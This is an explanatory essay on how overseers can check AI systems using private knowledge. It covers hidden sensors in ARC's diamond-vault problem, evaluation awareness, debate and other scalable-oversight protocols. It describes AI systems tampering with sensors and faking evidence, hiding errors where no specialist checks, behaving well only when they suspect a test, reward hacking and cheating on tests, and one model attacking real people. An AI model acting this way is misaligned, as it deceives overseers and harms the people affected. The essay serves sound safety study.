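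Christiano uses invented figures to show how this could fail. Suppose it takes N steps to expose tampering that took 10N + 100 steps. An AI that spends 200 steps on tampering is easy to catch, because 10 steps will expose it. If it spends 1,100 steps, exposing it takes 100, and faking the evidence from scratch may be just as quick, so more thorough tampering would look less suspicious.

### Who controls the data

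Maxwell replied that the owners control the AI's training data, and that without this control they would already have lost. If all the data predate the hidden sensor and leave out the owners' past actions, the AI is unlikely to learn a plan that accounts for that particular sensor.

To make the disagreement precise, Maxwell wrote the possible ways of answering as functions. A is the AI's sequence of actions, S1 is the camera's reading and S2 is the hidden sensor's reading:

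| Function | What it gives |
|---|---|
| D1(A, S1) | Where the diamond is, judging from the actions and the camera |
| H1(A, S1) | What a person who saw the actions and the camera would believe |
| H2(A, S1, S2) | What a person who also saw the hidden sensor would believe |
| P(A, S1) | A prediction of the hidden sensor's reading |
| H1′(A, S1) = H2(A, S1, P(A, S1)) | What a person would believe after seeing the camera and the predicted reading |

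Christiano worries that training will produce H1′. H1′ needs only the actions and the camera as inputs, but an AI that chose plans to score well on H1′ would have a reason to fool both sensors.

Maxwell's solution is to train a function F2(A, S1, S2) on examples that nobody could answer correctly without the hidden sensor. In some of these examples, the sensor correctly contradicts what the actions and the camera suggest. The owners then replace S2 with a fixed recording in which nothing happens, and use F2(A, S1, fixed recording) to score the AI's plans. The recording is always the same, so no plan can improve its score by changing what the real sensor would show. The owners can therefore still use the real sensor as a check.

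This removes the reward for fooling the hidden sensor, but it works only if the sensor points at something other than the diamond, such as the corridor outside. If it points at the diamond, the fixed recording always shows the diamond in place, and F2 has learned to rely on that recording over the camera. Every plan would score well, including one that lets the thief leave with the diamond. A sensor in the corridor would catch only the tampering that leaves signs there. Maxwell called the idea half-baked and did not rule out unintended consequences.

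Maxwell also suggested removing the AI's knowledge of certain kinds of sensor. Christiano doubted this would work, since an AI can hardly know much about human civilisation without knowing that people can build microphones. This objection is stronger for a language model trained on much of the public internet than for a system trained only on records from one vault. The developers of a language model may control its data in principle, but they can't easily remove every clue about how people check on things.

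Christiano required anyone proposing a method to show that it could not fail, so one consistent story of failure was enough to count against it. He said he was claiming only that these failures could happen, and had not tried to estimate how likely they were. His counterexamples show that a hidden sensor guarantees nothing against an AI of unlimited ability. They are much weaker evidence that the sensor would fail against a particular system, especially one that can't act on most of its surroundings. ARC describes small artificial versions of the vault, such as a grid with pushable rocks, in which it sees very little reason to expect the human simulator to be easier to learn.

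ARC later looked for a check that does not need another view of the vault. The plan was to take cases in which the diamond appears on camera because it is really there, and explain how the AI's internal calculations lead it to predict that picture. The overseer would then check whether the same explanation holds in a new case. If someone has stolen the diamond and the picture is unchanged, the AI must be predicting that picture for a different reason. The idea is attractive because a thief who controls every sensor still can't make the diamond appear for the normal reason. But when ARC described the plan, it had no adequate definition of an explanation, and it thought there was a good chance that finding the explanations would be impossible.

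### What training can guarantee

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, stated the problem mathematically. They represent the AI's situation as a causal influence diagram, a network of facts, decisions and scores in which arrows show what affects what. Whoever makes a decision can observe the facts with arrows into it, and all other facts are latent. Neptune, for instance, was latent for astronomers until Johann Galle observed it through a telescope in September 1846. In such a diagram, the telescope adds an arrow from Neptune to Galle's decision. A hidden sensor would likewise add an arrow from the fact it detects to the overseer's decision.

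The paper's main definitions are:

- An answer is truthful if it is true.
- An answer is honest if it gives the value that the AI's own model makes most probable, given what the AI has observed.
- An AI is robustly capable if it behaves optimally, as measured by its score, however conditions change.
- A training strategy consists of a scoring rule that uses only facts the developers can observe, a way of collecting examples, and an algorithm that turns the original AI and the examples into a retrained AI.

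An honest answer can be false, as when a football referee repeats in good faith a mistake made by linesmen who are right 99% of the time. But Friedl and colleagues prove that if an AI's observations are enough to settle a question, its best guess will always be right above some level of capability. Honest answers are then the same as true ones, so rewarding true answers looks like a promising way to get honest ones.

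This fails if the evaluator makes mistakes that the AI can learn to predict. Suppose the vault is dark in 50 of 1,000 training examples, and the evaluator wrongly says that the diamond is gone in all 50. An honest AI that knows the diamond is still there scores 950, while an AI that predicts the evaluator's answers scores 1,000. The paper proves that every robustly capable AI will then be an evaluation simulator, a generalisation of ARC's human simulator. Random mistakes don't necessarily cause this problem, because the AI can't predict them.

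Even an evaluator that makes no mistakes in training does not guarantee an honest AI. If it would make mistakes elsewhere, the honest AI and the simulator both get full marks in training, and a training strategy that is indifferent between robustly capable AIs may produce either. This follows from a more general result about goal misgeneralisation, in which an AI stays competent in new conditions but pursues a goal that only coincided with the intended one during training.

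The paper's title is easy to misread. The theorem rules out a guarantee of an honest AI, but an honest AI may still be the more likely outcome. "Indifferent" means that, for all the developers know, training could produce either AI, so the theorem would not apply to a method that reliably favoured honest ones. The paper also assumes that the AI and its developers divide the world into the same variables. The results about capable AIs and predictable mistakes assume that the AI's decision affects only its score, so they cover an AI that answers questions about the vault but not one that can tamper with it.

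The theorem suggests that a hidden sensor would be most useful in cases where the camera is misleading and the sensor shows the truth, because the honest AI and the simulator differ only when the evaluator would be wrong. An AI that knows the truth in such a case but repeats the evaluator's mistake is not honest. If it tells the truth, it may be honest, or it may be simulating someone who can see the hidden sensor. Once the owners use these cases for training, the cases no longer work as a test, and the theorem applies again to any situation that would fool both the camera and the sensor.

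### Whether a scene is a test

People who test AI systems also rely on private knowledge, like a manager who schedules a fire drill. An AI that behaves well in a test may behave well in general, or only when it thinks it might be in a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) defines evaluation awareness as an AI system's ability to recognise a test, and evaluation invariance as the extent to which it behaves the same whether or not it thinks it is in one.

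The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models before release, reported in December 2026 on how easily monitors can catch a misbehaving AI agent. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make agents easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs of one test. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

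A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without being able to detect tests. If that possibility also came up in 96% of Mythos 5.2's ordinary work, its appearance would not help anyone tell tests from real use. It matters more whether the model can tell the two apart and whether it then behaves differently.

There is some evidence that a closely related model behaves differently when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a test designed to tempt it to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference (57% and 53%). These figures come from one test environment and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls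 them very tentative. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws, though it hardly cheated on most of the tests designed to tempt it, so its good results on those tests may overstate how honest it is elsewhere.

Anthropic's investigators looked for evaluation awareness using tools that read a model's internal state, and a judge scored whether the model treated the situation as a test and let that affect a substantive choice. The judge found this in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, it is hard to know how far to discount the audit's other findings.

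Internal readings are useful because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic describes evaluation awareness in the earlier Mythos 5 as significant and "not always verbalized". Testers can also hide this awareness from themselves by rewinding a conversation whenever the model mentions a test and keeping the version in which it doesn't. The model may still recognise the test in that version. This is the same mistake as checking the hidden sensor repeatedly until some version of the AI passes.

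Even the people who run the tests can disagree about what a good result means. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. The newer models may have been trained better, or they may have recognized that they were being evaluated. The test results fit both explanations, as with the two ways of answering in the vault.

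An AI could also make the tester's secret useless without recognising any test. In *Plan B for Alignment*, Brazilek and Ornament (2026) discuss a covertly misaligned AI that behaves as though it is in a test unless it is sure that it isn't. This is similar to Christiano's AI that allows for sensors that may not exist. Such an AI would pass every convincing test, but it would also behave well in real use while it remained unsure, so they propose making real use look more like a test. The overseer would then only have to prevent the AI from becoming certain that a scene is real, and would no longer have to hide which scenes are tests.

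That could backfire with an AI that is less careful when it thinks nothing is real. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people unconnected to the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were part of the evaluation. An overseer who knew the targets were real would have had good reason to tell it. But a mistaken belief can't fully explain the attacks, because Mythos 5 also attacked often in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people.

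Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour is weaker evidence of alignment if the model may have recognised the test. So when testers are no longer the only ones who know a test is staged, they can still learn from a model's failures, but they have less reason to trust its passes.

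## Whether narrow knowledge is enough to check broad work

A hidden sensor lets an overseer check one fact, but AI systems also produce work that depends on more facts than any one person knows. A diagnosis may involve a dozen medical specialties. A delivery plan for a large building may depend on things that only the caretaker, the receptionist or the kitchen staff know. Each of them might spot an error without being able to confirm that the whole plan is right.

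Researchers have tried to use such narrow knowledge by pooling many small judgments, by having AI systems argue until their dispute comes down to a point a person can decide, and by having a person question an AI one detail at a time.

### Estimating accuracy from wrong answers

*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* shows how to estimate an AI system's accuracy even if nobody knows the right answers. The method uses complementary labels, which rule out an answer, such as a cardiologist's judgment that a patient's problem is not in the heart.

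Suppose each question has K possible answers, and each answer belongs to a different specialist's field. For every question, an organiser picks one specialist at random and asks whether the correct answer is the one in their field. If the specialist says yes, the organiser knows the correct answer. If the specialist says no, the organiser has a complementary label, which identifies one wrong answer. Because the organiser picks at random, each wrong answer is equally likely to be ruled out.

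She then counts how often the AI gave the answer that the specialist ruled out. When the AI is right, this can't happen. When the AI is wrong, it has chosen one of K − 1 wrong answers, so the chance that the specialist ruled out the same one is 1/(K − 1). If A is the AI's accuracy and q is the share of its answers that match the ruled-out option, then:

q = (1 − A) / (K − 1), and therefore A = 1 − (K − 1)q

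Suppose she has complementary labels for 400 questions with four options each, and the AI's answer matches the ruled-out option 40 times. Then q is 0.1, and the estimated accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.1, or 70%. The 40 matches are definite errors, and the estimate implies another 80 that the specialists did not catch.

Multiplying q by 3 also multiplies its sampling error by 3, so the estimate is less precise than one from full answers. To match the precision of n full answers, the organiser needs n × (1 + (K − 2)/A) complementary labels. With four options and 70% accuracy, that is 3.86 times as many. Her 400 labels therefore give the same precision as about 104 full answers, and the estimate of 70% has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. This multiple rises quickly with more options and a less accurate AI, reaching 71 with 16 options and 20% accuracy.

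The paper's experiments confirm this arithmetic. On MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option exam questions, GPT-5-nano was right 78.0% of the time. An estimate from 300 full answers gave 78.3%, with a standard error of 2.4 points. An estimate from 300 complementary labels gave 77.0%, but with a standard error of 8.0 points. Combining the 300 full answers with 2,700 complementary labels gave 78.0% and reduced the standard error to 1.8 points.

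A second set of tests used subjects that divide more naturally between specialists. In one, an AI sorted 496 Japanese company reports into 16 industries. Complementary labels alone put its accuracy at 10.8%, but the standard error was 16.5 points, making the estimate too imprecise to be useful. On a much larger collection of medical abstracts, complementary labels estimated accuracy at 68.8% and full answers at 70.4%, both with standard errors of about one point. The researchers also used complementary labels to guide an automated search for better AI agents. The resulting agents outperformed workflows designed by hand.

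No specialists took part in the experiments. The researchers generated the labels from answer keys, so the results don't show whether real cardiologists can reliably say when a problem lies outside their field.

### When specialists are missing or mistaken

The formula depends on each wrong answer being equally likely to be ruled out. According to the paper, asking people for the most plausible wrong answer would break this assumption, because the AI may tend to choose the same answers. Suppose the AI is wrong on 120 of the 400 questions, and half of those errors, rather than a third, match the ruled-out option. With 60 matches, the formula would give an accuracy of 55% instead of the true 70%.

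The opposite error, an estimate that is too high, is more dangerous. If all the AI's mistakes are in a field where the organiser has no specialist, none will produce a match and the estimate will be 100%. An AI could hide its errors by making them in such a field. The researchers found that the method still works when some answers are correct more often than others, but did not test it with too few specialists in some fields.

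Specialists' mistakes also distort the estimate. If 5% of the labels rule out the correct answer, an AI that is right 70% of the time will choose the ruled-out option in about 52 cases out of 400, and its estimated accuracy will fall to 61%.

Even an accurate estimate is little help in judging a particular answer. Of the 360 answers that did not match, 280 are right, so an answer that passes this check is 78% likely to be right, compared with 70% beforehand. That is a small improvement for a patient deciding whether to accept the diagnosis.

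If the specialists are as reliable as the method assumes, an organisation could check an AI's answer more directly by sending it to the specialist in the field the AI chose. If the AI places the trouble in the heart, the cardiologist can say whether that is right, so one yes-or-no question checks the answer as well as a full diagnosis would. However, the organisation can collect random labels once and use them to score any number of AI systems, and the specialists can't be swayed by the AI's answer because they never see it.

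A cardiologist's general knowledge of hearts is mostly capability, which a better model could match. But the same arithmetic applies to private facts. A caretaker who can't plan a delivery route can still rule out the side entrance. The even draw is hard to arrange for private facts, because people know about the places where they happen to work, and there may be nobody who knows the relevant facts about the loading bay.

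### Reducing a dispute to one step

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person decides who is right. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems whose work people can't check directly. They hoped the judge wouldn't have to solve the problem, because each debater has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculate how little the judge may need to read. One debater, Alice, carries out a long calculation and writes down the result of every step. The other, Bob, either accepts the calculation or points to one step whose result he says doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge checks only that step. An honest Bob can point to a mistake if Alice has made one, but a dishonest Bob will find no faulty step in a correct calculation.

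For a calculation with m simple logical steps, the judge needs to read only log₂(m) + 3 bits. The first log₂(m) bits identify the step Bob chose, and the other three are that step's two inputs and its result. For a calculation with a million steps, the judge reads about 23 bits, and doubling the number of steps adds one more.

Having a rival AI raise objections looks ideal for an overseer with narrow knowledge. Suppose an AI draws up a delivery schedule for 200 offices, and a rival AI objects that the schedule relies on the side entrance being open. A caretaker who knows nothing about logistics can settle whether it is open. But the rival must first identify the side entrance as a possible weak point.

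The theory of debate usually assumes this problem away. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) sets out a standard model that treats human judgment as an oracle, a function that returns an answer to any question. The judge and both debaters can consult the oracle, so the debaters can find out what the person would say about any step before they choose which one to dispute. If only the caretaker knows that the ramp flooded this morning, the debaters can't consult that knowledge, and they may spend the whole debate on fuel costs.

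### Protocols that need few human judgments

Debate has other demanding assumptions. The two AI systems must be equally capable, and one must be truthful, as Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) point out in *How to Avoid Debate*. A dishonest debater may also be able to make an argument whose flaw is very hard to find. Chen, Kalai and Xi therefore ask when a person could check a single AI with only a few judgments.

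One way to check broad work with narrow knowledge is to spot-check it. The AI completes a task that depends on many small human judgments, such as whether each passage of a long contract is acceptable, and predicts what the person would say about each. It must commit to these predictions before learning which ones the person will check. This works if changing a small share of the judgments would not change the result. A dishonest AI then has to falsify more than that share to change the result, and random checks are likely to catch it. If it must falsify at least 1% of the judgments, 300 random checks will find a false one about 95% of the time.

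The actual protocols are more complicated, because later questions may depend on earlier answers. In the most efficient version for robust tasks, though, the number of human judgments depends on how robust the result is, not on the size of the task. Chen and colleagues also cite a proof that no such protocol can work for every task. If the result depends on every judgment being right, the person has to check them all.

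A private fact that settles a case makes the result fragile. A delivery plan can fail because the ramp is flooded, even if 999 of its 1,000 judgments are correct. Checking 300 of those judgments at random would find the problem only 30% of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks more robust by asking several people and taking the majority answer. That helps with random mistakes, but if only the caretaker has seen the flood, the others will outvote him.

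### What human judges have done with debates

The best-known experiments on debate tested a different division of knowledge, in which the debaters could read a text and the judges could not. In 2023, Michael and colleagues had people judge such debates and compared the results with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge asks questions. People judged more accurately after debates, and many of their errors in consultancies arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. In 2024, Khan and colleagues used the same arrangement with language models as debaters and found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges. Making the debaters more persuasive also made the judges more accurate.

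In both experiments, the debaters had the decisive information and the judge had to get it from them. A debater who quotes the text gives the judge a fact she lacked, and an opponent can add what the first debater left out. By contrast, an overseer with private knowledge already has the decisive fact but needs to recognise that it matters. When Kenton and colleagues tested debates with AI judges in 2024 without a hidden text, the debates did not consistently help judges do better than answering directly.

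More recent results for people are somewhat better. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), 507 people judged statements on ten little-known scientific and technological subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each question paired a true statement with a false one, and Claude Opus 4.5 argued for both in short turns. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the subject. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy made no significant difference.

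People still got more than two in five questions wrong after the debate, when a coin toss would get half wrong. Weighted voting among several judges did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. The effect on AI judges varied by model. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 had a statistically insignificant drop from 85.3% to 78.9%.

An overseer who is alone in knowing something may be persuaded to give it up. When panels of similar judges discussed a question, judges in the minority who started with the right answer often abandoned it. They did so more often than mistaken judges in the minority adopted the right answer, even when the correct judges had been more confident. In diverse panels, the pattern was reversed. However, these judges held only opinions, and someone who can say "I saw the ramp this morning" may be harder to persuade otherwise.

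Debaters can also win votes with rhetorical tricks. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) showed 369 people AI debates about who was guilty in a detective story they had not read. In most of the debates, one side used a trick such as jargon, padding or a logical fallacy. The tricks shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether its suspect was guilty or innocent. The researchers had kept only tricks that swayed at least one of six AI judges, so randomly chosen tricks might have had less effect. But an AI trained to win debates would also learn to use the tricks that sway judges.

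A judge who knew where one of the suspects had been that night would have needed the arguments less. She would also have been harder to manipulate, because debaters can't easily tailor an argument to a fact they don't know she has.

Researchers are also using debate to train AI systems, with other AI systems as judges. Carro and colleagues describe the first evidence that such training reduces reward hacking, in which a system learns to score well without doing what its designers intended. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one model proposes a solution, another criticises it, the first replies, and then a judge decides. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites an earlier comparison of oversight methods across four games. For a given gap in ability between overseer and AI, debate did best, but every method succeeded less often as the AI grew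 stronger.

### Accepting a claim after many small checks

In everyday use, a person usually has one AI system and no opponent to challenge it. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) studies how a person in this position could decide whether to accept the system's claim by asking for details and checking them. The idea comes from interactive proofs in computer science, where a weak verifier questions a powerful but untrusted prover. The classical theory assumes that the verifier never makes a mistake, but the paper allows for human error.

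Their guarantees depend on two limits for each round of checking:

- q is the highest chance that a false claim passes the check when the person carries it out correctly.
- c is the lowest chance that the person carries it out correctly.

In the worst case, a check that she carries out wrongly always passes, so the chance that a false claim passes one round is at most 1 − c(1 − q). She rejects the claim as soon as a check fails and accepts it only after enough checks have passed. If the limits c and q are the same in every round, the chance that a false claim passes n checks is at most [1 − c(1 − q)]ⁿ.

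More checks also give a true claim more opportunities to fail because of a human mistake. If the AI always answers adequately, a true claim survives n checks with a probability of at least cⁿ. Suppose each check catches at least half of false claims when she does it correctly:

| Checks the claim must pass | False claim accepted, if c = 90% | True claim accepted, if c = 90% | False claim accepted, if c = 99% | True claim accepted, if c = 99% |
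|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | at most 55% | at least 90% | at most 51% | at least 99% |
| 3 | at most 17% | at least 73% | at most 13% | at least 97% |
| 6 | at most 3% | at least 53% | at most 2% | at least 94% |

Someone who gets one check in ten wrong can keep false claims out but may also reject almost half of the true ones, while someone who gets one in a hundred wrong can keep false claims out and reject far fewer true ones. So breaking a claim into small checks helps only if the checks are easy enough to do almost perfectly.

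The value of q must come from the task itself, because the AI's answers can't be trusted to supply it. For example, a known method lets a person check the product of two large matrices (tables of numbers) without redoing the multiplication. The person multiplies both sides of the equation by a random list of zeros and ones. Each check exposes a wrong product at least half the time. In one worked example, five checks limit the chance of accepting a wrong product to 3.3%, compared with 6.2% for a person who does the full multiplication once. This advantage depends on how tiring each task is assumed to be. If the full multiplication were half as demanding as assumed, it would also meet the researchers' targets.

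Many practical tasks offer much weaker checks. Zhang and colleagues consider a conference schedule with ten sessions and 100 requirements, such as no speaker being in two places at once. If the schedule breaks only one requirement, a random check has a 1% chance of finding it. A person who is right 90% of the time would need 332 passed checks to bring the risk of accepting a bad schedule below 5%, and over that many checks she would almost certainly fail a good schedule by mistake. She would do better to go through all 100 requirements once.

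The other limit, c, is harder to justify. It has to hold even if the AI presents accurate information in a confusing way, so a person's average success rate isn't enough to establish it. Rhetorical tricks affected Liu and colleagues' judges, which suggests that this is a real concern. The claim must also be either true or false and stay fixed while the person checks it, which excludes many questions about what people want.

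Zhang and colleagues have not yet tested the method on people. Their simulations used AI systems in both roles and left out the formal checks and stopping rule. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 deliberately defended wrong answers to graduate-level science questions, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 6% of them, or 9% when Sonnet was told it faced a weaker model. But challenging the AI does not help a verifier who can't tell a good reply from a bad one. On harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam, without deliberate deception, Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong initial answers and 25% of its right ones.

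Knowing one private fact can be enough to reject broad work, because a claim can be rejected after a single failed check. A caretaker who knows about the flood can check the side entrance first and, if it fails, reject the plan without understanding the rest. But if the entrance is fine, he has learned little about the other 99 requirements. To accept the plan safely, he needs some way of covering everything that could be wrong with it.

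### A judge who knows something the debaters do not

None of these experiments with human judges gave the judge a decisive fact that the debaters lacked. Zhang and colleagues propose a study to compare one overall check with a series of small ones, but it is not designed to test the effect of facts that only the judge knows either. An experiment that tested this could distinguish between the four views of what human overseers contribute.

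Judges could choose between two delivery plans after reading a building's records. In a third of cases, the judge would also learn a fact that is missing from the records and determines which plan is better, such as that the ramp flooded this morning. In another third, she would learn something equally striking that makes no difference, such as that someone has repainted the lobby. In the rest, she would learn nothing extra. The irrelevant facts are essential because, if every extra fact were decisive, a judge who overruled the AI whenever she had one would look like an expert.

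Some judges would decide alone, some after seeing an AI's recommendation, and some after a debate. In half of the debates, the researchers would tell the debaters that the judge might know something the records leave out, without saying what. The debaters could then point out which facts would change the answer. In this most hopeful case for debate, AI systems with broad knowledge work out which facts matter, and a person with narrow knowledge supplies them. If the debaters never mention the side entrance, the judge has to realize on her own that the flood matters.

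The researchers would need to choose facts whose importance is not obvious. If judges who know about the flood are right 95% of the time on their own, a debate can barely improve their accuracy. The experiment would also have to be large, because detecting a rise in accuracy from 60% to 70% takes about 350 independent judgments per condition, or around 4,200 for the 12 conditions described here.

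Two additions to the experiment would cover the remaining views. The researchers could repeat it with a more capable AI that has the same records, and then with one that also has a camera at the entrance or access to staff messages. They could run a separate version in which the private fact is the judge's own preference, such as which of two offices she would rather work in. They would ask her again a week later, with no AI involved, and compare that answer with her first one and with the AI's prediction.

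The researchers could commit to the following interpretations before collecting any data:

| View | Result that would support it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| People hold information that no algorithm can recover | Judges with the decisive fact do better than the AI alone, and a more capable AI with the same records does not catch up | The more capable AI infers the fact from the records and does as well as the informed judges |
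| People are the authority on what they want | The judge's first answer predicts her later one better than the AI does | The AI predicts her later answer at least as well as her first answer does |
| AI will acquire what it lacks | The judges' lead disappears once the AI has the camera or the messages | The lead remains after the AI has every source that the organisation could realistically give it |
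| People waste what they know | The decisive fact improves judges' accuracy much less after AI advice or a debate than when they decide alone | The fact improves their accuracy by at least as much after AI advice or a debate |

Several of these views could be correct at once. Judges might know things the AI doesn't, lose most of that advantage after reading a recommendation, and lose the rest when a camera gives the AI the same information. The result about people's wishes would show only who knows more about them, not who has the right to choose.

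Comparing the two kinds of debate would also show whether an AI has to know that a private fact exists before it can help someone use it. If judges do well only when the debaters have been told that such a fact may exist, an organisation would need to tell its AI systems that the people checking them may know more than the records contain. That would help honest systems ask better questions, but it would also prompt a dishonest one to look for what its overseers know.
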